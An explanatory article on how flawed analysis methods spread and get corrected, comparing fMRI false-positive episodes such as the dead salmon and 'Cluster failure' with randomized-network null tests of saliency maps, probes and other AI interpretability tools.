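# How flawed analysis methods spread and get corrected: neuroimaging's record and its lessons for AI interpretability

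## Brain scans, neural networks and what makes an analysis method flawed

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. It dates from the early 1990s and became the main method for studying the human mind by scanning people while they perform tasks. Interpretability, a younger field, is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers in both fields start with far more numbers than anyone can look at, so they rely on standard tools to reduce them to a coloured map, a label or a diagram. In both fields, researchers have run these tools on something that could not contain what the tools were meant to find (a dead fish in one case, networks with random weights in the other) and still got convincing results.

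Brain imaging's series of crises over flawed analysis methods began around 2006, long enough ago to see which practices its researchers fixed and which they continued anyway. Interpretability researchers are at an earlier stage.

### From scan to statistical map

Nerve cells that work harder use more energy, and fresh blood flows in to supply it. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood respond differently to a magnetic field, and the scanner detects the difference. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016), the signal usually peaks five or six seconds after a stimulus, returns to baseline at about twelve seconds, dips slightly below it, and settles after 25 to 30. The change is small, around 1% of the baseline or less.

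The fMRI signal is a change in blood, which is only a proxy for what neurons do. According to *Fostering reproducible fMRI research*, a 2017 editorial in Nature Communications, the exact relationship between the two is still unknown. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes an experiment in which Aniruddha Das and Yevgeniy Sirotin recorded neurons and blood flow at the same spot in monkeys. When the animals expected a dot that never appeared, blood flow changed dramatically while the neurons stayed silent.

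Scanner software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 3 mm on a side. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis calculated that one voxel holds around 5.5 million neurons. The scanner records a new value for each voxel every two or three seconds, so a session produces a series of hundreds of values or more for each one.

The simplest study compares two conditions. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, give the example of volunteers who listen to grammatically correct and incorrect sentences. Before comparing the conditions, researchers correct for head movement, warp each brain onto a common template so that a given coordinate refers to roughly the same place in everyone, and blur the images slightly to average out noise. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that with a blur two voxels wide, more than 90% of the signal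 at any point comes from the surrounding voxels.

The software then fits a statistical model to each voxel separately:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the series of values measured at the voxel. X is what that series would look like if the voxel responded to the task, which the software calculates from the timing of the experiment and the slow rise and fall of the blood response. β is the strength of the response, and ε is noise. At every voxel, each volunteer has one β for correct sentences and another for incorrect ones, and researchers test whether the two differ across the whole group. Voxels that pass the test are coloured, and the rest stay grey. The bright blobs in a published brain image therefore show where a statistical test was positive, and a different test or threshold can move, shrink or remove them.

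### Thresholds, false positives and multiple comparisons

The test at each voxel yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions really had the same effect. Researchers report a finding when the p-value falls below an agreed significance threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, when there is no real effect, one test in twenty will still produce a false positive, a reported effect that does not exist. That rate may be tolerable for an experiment with one test.

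An fMRI analysis has a test for every voxel, roughly 50,000 of them at a 3 mm resolution. Running many tests at once, so that some pass by chance, is the problem of multiple comparisons, and the arithmetic takes one line:

50,000 independent voxels without signal × 0.001 = 50 false positives, on average

At a threshold of 0.05, the average would be 2,500 false positives. Real voxels are not independent, since neighbours resemble each other, partly because of the blurring. That leaves the average at 50, but the false positives tend to appear in clumps, which look much like active regions.

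Soares and colleagues recount that an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 was the common standard in early fMRI work. It stayed popular as the cut-off for single voxels. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* reviewed 100 papers, of which 78 stated a single-voxel cut-off. Of those 78, 25 used 0.001 and 24 used 0.05. Of all 100 papers, 81 reported some further correction.

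The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes one in a million for 50,000 voxels. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the brain below 5%, but it is so strict that many real effects fail too. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because researchers accept some false positives and limit their share among the voxels they report. The most widely used correction works with groups of voxels. Researchers pick a cluster-defining threshold, join neighbouring voxels that pass it, and test whether the resulting cluster is larger than chance would produce. This test depends on an estimate of how large chance clusters grow, which can be wrong.

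### Four tools for looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations. Training adjusts another set of numbers, the weights, which determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Researchers can read and change any of these numbers, an advantage brain scientists don't have. But a list of billions of weights doesn't explain a network by itself, so interpretability has its own mapping tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares these tools by the questions they address and the form their answers take.

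A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a trained network's output. For a photograph that the network has classified as a dog, the method scores each pixel, often by calculating how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers then lay the scores over the photograph as a heat map. For text, the method scores words instead of pixels.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict labels supplied by the researcher, such as the part of speech of each word, from one layer's activations on many inputs. The result is an accuracy figure. High accuracy means that the labeled property can be read from that layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property.

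A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels on a large collection of activations from the network being studied. It learns to reconstruct each activation as accurately as possible by combining a few "features" from a long list. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The result is something like a dictionary of the concepts the studied network is supposed to contain.

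Circuit analysis starts with a network and a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence. Researchers disable or overwrite components one after another and observe how the output changes. This gives them a circuit, a subset of the components claimed to carry out the behaviour, usually drawn as a diagram. To check its faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the network computes, they commonly disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output differs from the full network's.

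### What makes a method flawed

A method is flawed if someone who follows it carefully, on the kind of data it is meant for, will get wrong answers more often than the method is supposed to allow. This definition excludes errors made with a sound method, such as swapping two condition labels or scanning six people where sixty were needed. Those errors mostly affect one paper, and another team that repeats the work has a fair chance of noticing them. If the method itself is at fault, a repeat with the same method may reproduce the error or produce a new one that looks just as good. The definition also excludes fraud, because a fraudster knows the result is false, while people who use a flawed method generally believe what they publish.

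It is harder to distinguish a flawed method from a sound one used outside its assumptions. Cluster testing in fMRI is a still arguable case. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the main software packages on scans of people at rest and found far too many false clusters when the cluster-defining threshold was 0.01. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the failure occurs only at such lenient thresholds, where approximations in the underlying theory no longer hold. On that view, the method is sound and its users chose a bad threshold. In a Retraction Watch interview, *Is the bulk of fMRI data questionable?* (2016), Anders Eklund instead faulted the methods, saying that they work well in some cases but fail to model the noise from the scanner. His co-author Thomas Nichols added that even at the stricter threshold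 of 0.001, the error rate was almost always somewhat above the intended 5%.

Whether a reader should trust a published map depends on how the method behaves at the settings people use. The 0.01 threshold was the default in FSL, one of the three big packages, and most FSL users kept it, according to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*. Nichols reproduces a tally of 480 studies in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a pair of blog posts. In that tally, 44 of the 68 FSL studies used 0.01, compared with 20 of the 298 that used the rival package SPM. It seems fair to count a default as part of the method, so cluster testing at 0.01 was a flawed method, whatever the theory permits at stricter settings.

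This is also how one flaw gets into thousands of papers whose authors did nothing unusual. Nichols roughly estimated the number, starting from about 40,000 fMRI papers and assuming that 80% contained original data. Of those, 59% corrected for multiple comparisons; of the corrected ones, 79% used cluster tests; and of the cluster studies, 24% set the threshold at 0.01 or looser. That gives about 15,000 papers with corrected cluster tests and roughly 3,500 with the riskiest setting. Another 13,000 made no correction at all, so this flaw didn't affect them, but they had an older and cruder one. *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018) later put the share of fMRI studies with the riskiest setting at 10% or more.

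Those are counts of papers exposed to the flaw, and many of their findings may be right. A strong effect stays significant after the biased p-value is corrected, while a weak one may be noise. Telling which findings are right means reanalyzing each study's data, and Eklund pointed out that most of the original data are unavailable.

### Four kinds of failure

An analysis method can be flawed in several ways, and fixing one flaw can leave another in place. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of flaw in interpretability, and their scheme fits brain imaging well enough.

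Estimation error occurs when a result depends on chance, such as which people happen to be sampled. If you ask ten people at a bus stop how the town will vote, ten people at another stop may give a different answer. Failing to correct for multiple comparisons leads to this kind of error, and results that shift with the random starting point of an analysis are another example. Science News reports a case from brain imaging in which Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues found 13 brain regions that differed between men and women during a language task. They then mixed the men and women into random groups and found 14 regions that differed between those groups. More data and ordinary statistical care help with this kind of error.

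A method is misspecified when even the best explanation it allows fits the data badly. For example, a straight line fitted to a year of daily temperatures will miss the summer peak, however carefully we place it. More measurements would not fix this; the method has to allow a different shape, such as a curve.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Suppose a receipt shows a total of £10 for a coffee and a cake. The coffee may have cost £3 and the cake £7, or the other way round. A hundred identical receipts would not settle which is right, but a receipt for a coffee alone would.

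The remaining kind of flaw is a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim. A hungry baby cries, but as Science News notes, a crying baby may just as easily be tired, feverish or wet. A parent can measure the crying accurately and still be wrong about the hunger. In interpretability, the standard example is a researcher who shows that a probe can read a concept from a network's activations and then reports that the network computes that concept.

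Méloux and colleagues also give the scheme a mathematical form. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and score it on a set of questions, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Under misspecification, even the lowest achievable L is high. Under non-identifiability, two or more incompatible explanations tie for the lowest L. Estimation error comes in because researchers can only calculate L from a finite sample of questions and inputs, and the explanation that wins on the sample may not be the best one overall. In a mismatch, the average runs over questions other than those the claim is about.

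A single result can have more than one of these four flaws. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the most fundamental of them for interpretability, because better statistics alone do not remove it. They acknowledge a rival view that each flaw is specific to a particular tool and that better tools will fix it.

### Main episodes in both fields

- 2006: Russell Poldrack sets out the problem of reverse inference in brain imaging.
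- 2009: Craig Bennett and colleagues report apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.
- 2009: Edward Vul and colleagues, and separately Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, criticise circular analysis in brain imaging.
- 2013: Button and colleagues warn about small samples in neuroscience.
- 2016: Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson publish *Cluster failure*.
- 2018: Julius Adebayo and colleagues test saliency maps on networks with randomized weights.
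- 2018–2019: Conneau and colleagues, then Hewitt and Manning, try probes on randomized representations.
- 2020: Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues compare many teams' analyses of one fMRI dataset.
- 2021: Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an "interpretability illusion" in a language model.
- 2025: Heap and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to randomly initialized networks.
- 2025: Méloux and colleagues find many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour in toy networks.

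## False positives in brain imaging: the dead salmon and the cluster error

The best-known demonstration of what uncorrected multiple comparisons can do is a conference poster about a fish. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned one mature salmon, about 18 inches long and 3.8 lbs in weight, which was already dead. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. Each of the 15 photographs stayed on the screen for 10 seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after it. (In a longer journal version under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe 48 photographs in blocks of four. The results are the same.)

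They then analysed the scan as if it came from a person. After blurring the images, they tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, and kept voxels with p < 0.001 that came in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 mm³ inside the brain cavity, and a smaller patch appeared in the spinal column. Chance alone would put about 8 voxels below the 0.001 threshold on average (8,064 × 0.001), and blurred noise tends to form clusters, so 16 is not surprising. The team repeated the test with two standard corrections, one controlling the false discovery rate and the other the chance of any false positive. No voxels passed with either correction, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

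A commonly used threshold can therefore make noise look like brain activity. The scan of one salmon doesn't show how many published findings arose that way, and methodologists already knew about the problem. Every major software package included a correction, and most researchers used one. Bennett and colleagues found a correction in 347 of 490 fMRI papers (71%) published in five journals in 2008, including 193 of 260 in NeuroImage, but in only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. They suspected that people skipped the correction to avoid losing results, and they complained that some researchers corrected one comparison but not another, depending on how each came out.

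### How a cluster test works

Researchers who did correct mostly used cluster tests, and these had a fault of their own. A cluster test has four steps:

1. Choose a cluster-defining threshold, such as p < 0.001, and keep only the voxels that pass it.
2. Join the surviving voxels that touch each other into clusters.
3. Work out how large the biggest cluster would be in a brain containing only noise, and find the size that it exceeds just 5% of the time.
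4. Report the clusters that are larger than this.

The reasoning, according to Stelzer and colleagues, is that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass by chance than one alone. If voxels were independent, a threshold of 0.001 would let a given voxel through one time in a thousand and a given pair one time in a million. But neighbouring voxels resemble each other, so pairs and larger groups pass by chance much more often. The third step therefore depends on knowing how smooth the noise is.

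AFNI, the third big package alongside SPM and FSL, finds the size cut-off by simulation. Its developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, describe how a program called 3dClustSim fills a grid with independent random numbers, blurs it to match the smoothness of the real data, applies the threshold and records the clusters, over and over. SPM and FSL use a formula from random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random surfaces. All three packages assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell curve:

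f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

Here r is the distance between the voxels, f(r) is how strongly their noise correlates, and b sets the width of the curve, which the software estimates from the data. In real scans the correlation drops quickly at first and then lingers. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two terms fits it well:

h(r) = a · exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) · exp(−r / c)

For example, if a = 0.6, b = 3.4 mm and c = 10 mm, two voxels 15 mm apart have a correlation of about 0.09, while the plain bell curve with the same b gives less than 0.0001. Noise that stays correlated over longer distances forms larger clumps, so software based on the bell curve will underestimate how large chance clusters grow, set the cut-off too low, and let too many of them pass.

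A loose cluster-defining threshold makes this worse. With a strict threshold, only the peaks of the noise survive, as small clusters whose width depends on how the noise is correlated over short distances, where the bell curve is roughly right. With a loose threshold, neighbouring peaks join into larger clusters whose size depends on correlation over long distances, where the bell curve is wrong. Cox and colleagues used both curves to compute cluster-size cut-offs from the scans of 198 people. The long-tailed curve gave much larger cut-offs at a threshold of 0.01, but the two were far closer at the stricter 0.001. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, suggest as a rule of thumb that the threshold is probably too loose if clusters have more than one peak.

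The standard formula also assumes that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, but it isn't. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) mapped false clusters and found them most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back, and least often in white matter.

### Millions of analyses with nothing to find

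That 2015 paper was an early version of *Cluster failure*. For the final version, the three researchers used scans of 499 healthy people lying at rest, which research teams in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu had made public. They invented task timings and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed them. Some analyses tested whether one group "responded" to the imaginary task, and others tested for a difference between two groups drawn at random from the same pool. The researchers counted any cluster as a false positive. A test with a 5% error rate should produce false positives in about 50 of every 1,000 analyses.

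The researchers tried many settings because laboratories use different ones. Three sites, four task timings, four amounts of blurring, two kinds of test and two group sizes make 192 combinations. Three ways of thresholding and five software functions bring the total to 2,880. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for about 2.9 million analyses.

In the worst combination, 70% of the analyses contained at least one false cluster, though the usual figures were lower. The ranges below for cluster tests follow Cox and colleagues' summary of the same results, which omits one very conservative FSL option.

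| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, corrected | About 5% or less |
| Clusters, threshold 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.01 | Mostly 15–40% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | Sometimes well above 5%, at worst 40% |

A permutation test gets its cut-off from the data. To compare two groups, the software randomly reassigns people between them, recalculates the map, records the size of the largest cluster and repeats this many times. The cut-off is the size that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. Because the shuffled maps contain the scanner's real noise, the test doesn't need an assumed curve to describe it. With a single group, the software instead flips the sign of some people's results at random, which works only if the noise is symmetric around zero.

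The 70% is the chance that an analysis of pure noise will contain at least one false cluster, not the share of reported clusters that are false. Suppose 100 studies each detect five real active regions and also have a 70% chance of reporting at least one false cluster. If false clusters occur independently, that chance implies an average of 1.2 per study. Together, the studies would report 500 real clusters and about 120 false ones, so 19% of the reported clusters would be false. If the same studies were looking for something that doesn't exist, every cluster they reported would be false. We can't tell from the error rate alone which situation a given literature is in.

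### The 40,000 studies

*Cluster failure* claimed in its opening summary that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". News coverage followed within days. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as Wired's "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". *Faulty Statistics Muddy fMRI Results* (Lewis) repeated the 40,000 figure and credited the work to a Boston hospital, although the researchers were at Linköping in Sweden and Warwick in England.

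Two years later Neuroskeptic pointed out that Eklund and colleagues had published similar results years earlier without attracting as much attention. In one earlier study they had run SPM on 1,484 resting scans, one person at a time, and found false positives in up to 70% of cases. That study didn't show whether group studies had the same problem, but the 2015 version of the paper had already reported rates of up to 60% for them. Neuroskeptic attributed the sudden interest to publication in a more prestigious journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), and to the 40,000 figure.

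That number was an estimate of the size of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols wrote on the NISOx blog that he regretted it, and he and his co-authors asked PNAS for a correction. The journal first declined, on the grounds that the change corrected an interpretation, not a fact, but agreed in July 2016. The new wording refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results. Nichols's own rough count of papers that used the riskiest setting is about 3,500, less than a tenth of the original figure.

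*Cluster Failure Revisited* lowered the count again, to 2,573, mostly because it used a narrower search that found 23,000 fMRI papers. The earlier calculation excluded the 20% of papers that contain no original data, but this one does not. Excluding them would give about 2,060. As a share of papers with original data, the count hardly changes from the earlier estimate, at around 11%.

### The bug and the developers' replies

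The "bug" in the headlines was a separate, much smaller problem that affected only AFNI. When 3dClustSim blurred its grid of random numbers, it treated everything outside the grid as zeros. This made a later rescaling step inaccurate, so the cut-offs were slightly too small. The error had been there for 15 years when Eklund and Nichols reported it to the AFNI team, who fixed it in May 2015, more than a year before the headlines, and logged the change as minor. Cox and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found that the bug had added at most 3 to 5 percentage points to the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.01, and 1 or 2 at 0.001.

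Cox, Chen and colleagues called the paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in a 2017 letter to PNAS, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*. They objected that Eklund and colleagues had summarised thousands of results by the single worst one, which AFNI hadn't produced. They noted that the permutation test had an error rate of up to 40% by the same standard. They are right that a typical range is more informative than a maximum, but the typical range at a threshold of 0.01 is still three to eight times the intended rate. In their own reruns, the results at that threshold were "still far too high" after the bug fix. They later added the long-tailed curve and a permutation test to AFNI.

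Scott Slotnick objected that resting scans are not free of signal, because a resting brain is active. In *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) answered that the same background activity continues during a task, where it counts as noise that the software has to handle. They had also split people who performed a real task into two random groups and found the same false positive rates. This is the stronger answer, because those groups differed only by chance.

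Flandin and Friston objected more narrowly that Eklund and colleagues had given every volunteer the same imaginary timing, so anything that happened at the same moment in every scan, such as the scanner settling down, could be mistaken for a response. Flandin and Friston reran one set of two-group comparisons at a threshold of 0.001, with voxels close to their original 3 mm, and got acceptable error rates. Voxel size may be part of the reason. Karsten Mueller and colleagues noted in a 2017 commentary that the error rate depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which Eklund and colleagues had left at the default of 2 mm.

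The 2018 follow-up, *Cluster Failure Revisited*, addressed several of these objections. It compared two made-up tasks instead of one, lengthened the rests, and in one design gave each person a different random timing. The false positive rates did not fall, and with random timing they were, if anything, slightly higher.

They also found out why the permutation test had failed on single groups. The Oulu scans had a strong artefact around a large vein at the top of the head, in the same place in many people. It looks like a shared response in a single group, but cancels out when two groups are compared. Removing such artefacts with software and testing for both increases and decreases brought the permutation test's false positive rate back to 5% at all three sites, although they had to retrain the software first for Oulu. The same cleaning didn't fix FSL's standard cluster test.

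False positives should be a fifth as common at a corrected significance level of 1% as at 5%. In the follow-up, they were 69% as common with FSL's standard test, even at the stricter cluster-defining threshold of 0.001. A corrected p-value of 0.01 from such a test in an older paper is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the researchers thought that large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 could survive a reanalysis.

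### What strict correction costs

Every correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a real effect gives a voxel an average test score of 4, on a scale where noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off for p < 0.001 is 3.09, and the voxel will pass it 82% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 50,000 voxels reduces the average number of false positives in a brain without any signal from 50 to 0.05, but it raises the cut-off to 4.75, which the same voxel will pass only 23% of the time.

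Cluster tests became popular because they miss fewer real effects, and correcting them reduces that advantage. In one of Eklund and colleagues' examples, with two groups of ten people and a threshold of 0.01, the permutation test required clusters about five times as large as AFNI did. AFNI would detect a real region between those two sizes, but the permutation test would miss it. However, AFNI's false positive rate in that example was around 30%, against about 5% for the permutation test, so much of AFNI's extra sensitivity came from allowing more false positives than its users had specified.

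In 2009, Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham, who worried about missed effects, proposed a compromise threshold of p < 0.005 in a group of at least ten voxels. They had checked it on scans of one group of 32 people, with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm, so ten voxels filled about 610 mm³. Cox and colleagues pointed out that many researchers now resample their scans to 2 mm, where ten voxels fill only 80 mm³, barely more than one of the original voxels. Eklund and colleagues tested a stricter version, p < 0.001 with at least 80 mm³, on scans of people at rest. With nearly every tool, it produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

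The worry about missed effects is still fair, especially in small studies, but readers can't tell what error rate they are accepting under a fixed rule of this kind, as they can when researchers control the false discovery rate. Bennett and colleagues also accept a lenient threshold when researchers use half of their data to choose a region and the other half to test it. On the NISOx blog, Nichols suggested publishing the complete statistical map from every study, including the voxels below the threshold, so that others can combine many studies and find effects too weak to detect in any one of them.

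## Testing interpretability tools on networks that have learned nothing

Eklund and colleagues had to find brain scans that should show no effect, and a critic could still object that a resting brain is active. Interpretability researchers can create a network that has learned nothing. In this null test, they keep a network's architecture (its layers, their sizes and how they connect), replace the learned weights with random numbers, and rerun the tool as before. If the output barely changes, it didn't depend on anything the network had learned.

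### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

The best-known null tests are those that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran on saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The simplest method they tested is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the network's score for a class such as "bird", and E(x) gives each pixel's effect on that score. Most of the other methods modify this one. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does much the same, but averages the gradient over a series of images running from blank to the real one. Guided BackProp discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which makes the picture cleaner. GradCAM draws a coarser map from the last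 convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by Guided BackProp's.

The researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3 one block at a time, starting at the output end, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. At each step they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

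The researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized, and Guided BackProp still marked plausible parts of the digit after label randomization. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks, but the signs of the pixel values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class,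 became random almost as soon as the top layers did.

The bird remains visible because these two methods multiply the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and what remains has the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and found that the structure of the image still dominated the product.

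They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The two looked strikingly similar. They explained the similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern stays the same inside a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter will trace the outlines of objects. They suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

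### Corrections to the test

A map may also stay the same because the task gives it no reason to change. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this confounds the original test, and that photographs with one centred object could have the same problem. They designed tasks in which a trained network ought to look somewhere in particular:

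- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular list of categories. It reached about 77%.

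Guided BackProp now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the combined pictures it marked the object that determined the answer. The plain gradient did the same, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in this test to prefer either method. Their evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, a kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues had found unreliable. But Yona and Greenfeld had built the tasks so that they knew the right answer, and a few clear changes in the maps are enough to refute the idea that Guided BackProp ignores the weights altogether.

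The next correction began when two tests gave conflicting results. In an occlusion test, researchers blur the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how far the network's score drops. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran one on 1,000 photographs in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, and Guided BackProp did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge a weakness of occlusion tests, which is that a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data. Still, they wanted to know why a method that fails the randomization test should do so well on this one.

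Part of the answer is the similarity score that researchers use to compare maps before and after randomization. A common one, SSIM, contains this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps then score 1, while two unrelated ones score about 0.005. Since a low score counts as a pass, a method that returned pure noise would pass with one of the best results possible. Gradients in deep networks look a good deal like noise, which helps the plain gradient for a reason unrelated to its quality as an explanation.

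Randomizing the upper layers also changes the network less than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry the signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

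They also proved that strong activations tend to keep their influence. If two groups have the same number of units and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit under random weights. Given these arguments, a map that changes little while the lower layers are still intact does not necessarily reveal a flaw in the method. The arguments are a weaker defense at the last step of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure, where the lower layers are random as well.

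Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passes the test if researchers keep the signs of the values in the maps they compare, but fails if they use absolute values.

If a method fails the test on one task, its map for that task isn't evidence of what the network learned, because a network that had learned nothing gives much the same map. The method may still be informative on another task. Passing the test shows even less, since noise passes too. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, and never to rank the methods that pass.

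### A p-value for interpretability

How different must two results be before a researcher can say that training made the difference? Méloux and colleagues answer with a statistical test that works for any interpretability tool. They published it in December 2025 in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which later became an ICML 2026 conference paper. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
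2. Run the tool on the trained network and record T.
3. Make B null networks, run the tool on each of them and record T every time.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null runs with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on a trained network, and 4 of 100 random networks do at least as well. Then p = 5/101, or 0.0495, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a fifth random network did at least as well, p would be 6/101, or 0.059, and the result would no longer count as significant.

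The added 1 counts the trained network's own result, because under the null hypothesis that result is one more random outcome. Without it, p would be zero whenever no null run matched the trained network's result, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that no finite number of runs can justify a p-value of zero in tests of this type. The test is valid for any B, but the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100.

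That lower limit on p matters when researchers run many tests. The base version of BERT, a widely studied language model, has 12 layers. If someone probes all 12 and applies a Bonferroni correction, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. No layer can reach that threshold with 100 null networks, however good its probe is, because doing so requires at least 239.

Méloux and colleagues write that no dead salmon artefacts can remain after full randomization. That is slightly too strong, since a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive for about one random network in twenty. They are more modest elsewhere, and call removing such artefacts a very low bar.

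They tried the test on three probes, with 100 null networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (1,000 sentences) | BERT | Every layer is better, by a wide margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (500 sentences) | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
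| Latitude and longitude of named places | pythia-160m | Far better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

The sentiment result is the most striking, because a researcher who compared the probe only with random guessing would have reported a large effect in every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over random networks grew towards the later layers and might have been significant in a larger sample.

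For places, the researchers repeated an experiment that had looked for "world models" in language models. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. R² was already about 0.45 in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and this was around 100 standard deviations better than guessing. With random layers on top of those embeddings, R² fell to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the final layers the difference was around 25 standard deviations. Here the test confirmed that training the layers improved the probe's results, but it supported a smaller claim than the original experiment had made.

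### What a random network inherits from its input

A probe that succeeds on a random network may be detecting real information about the input. A language model gives every word, or piece of a word, its own embedding. Even if the embeddings are random, "awful" has the same vector each time it appears, and that vector differs from the one for "superb". The average of the vectors in a review therefore contains a trace of which words are in it. Random layers mix these numbers without erasing them, and a probe can learn that the trace of "awful" goes with bad reviews. It would be a mistake to credit the network's training with this information.

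Parts of speech work in a similar way, since "the" is always an article. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much better the trained network does than the random one. In the place-name experiment, they randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so the 0.45 reflects learning in the embeddings, not in the layers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a probe can extract it, and "emergent" only if the pretrained layers do better than random ones of the same design.

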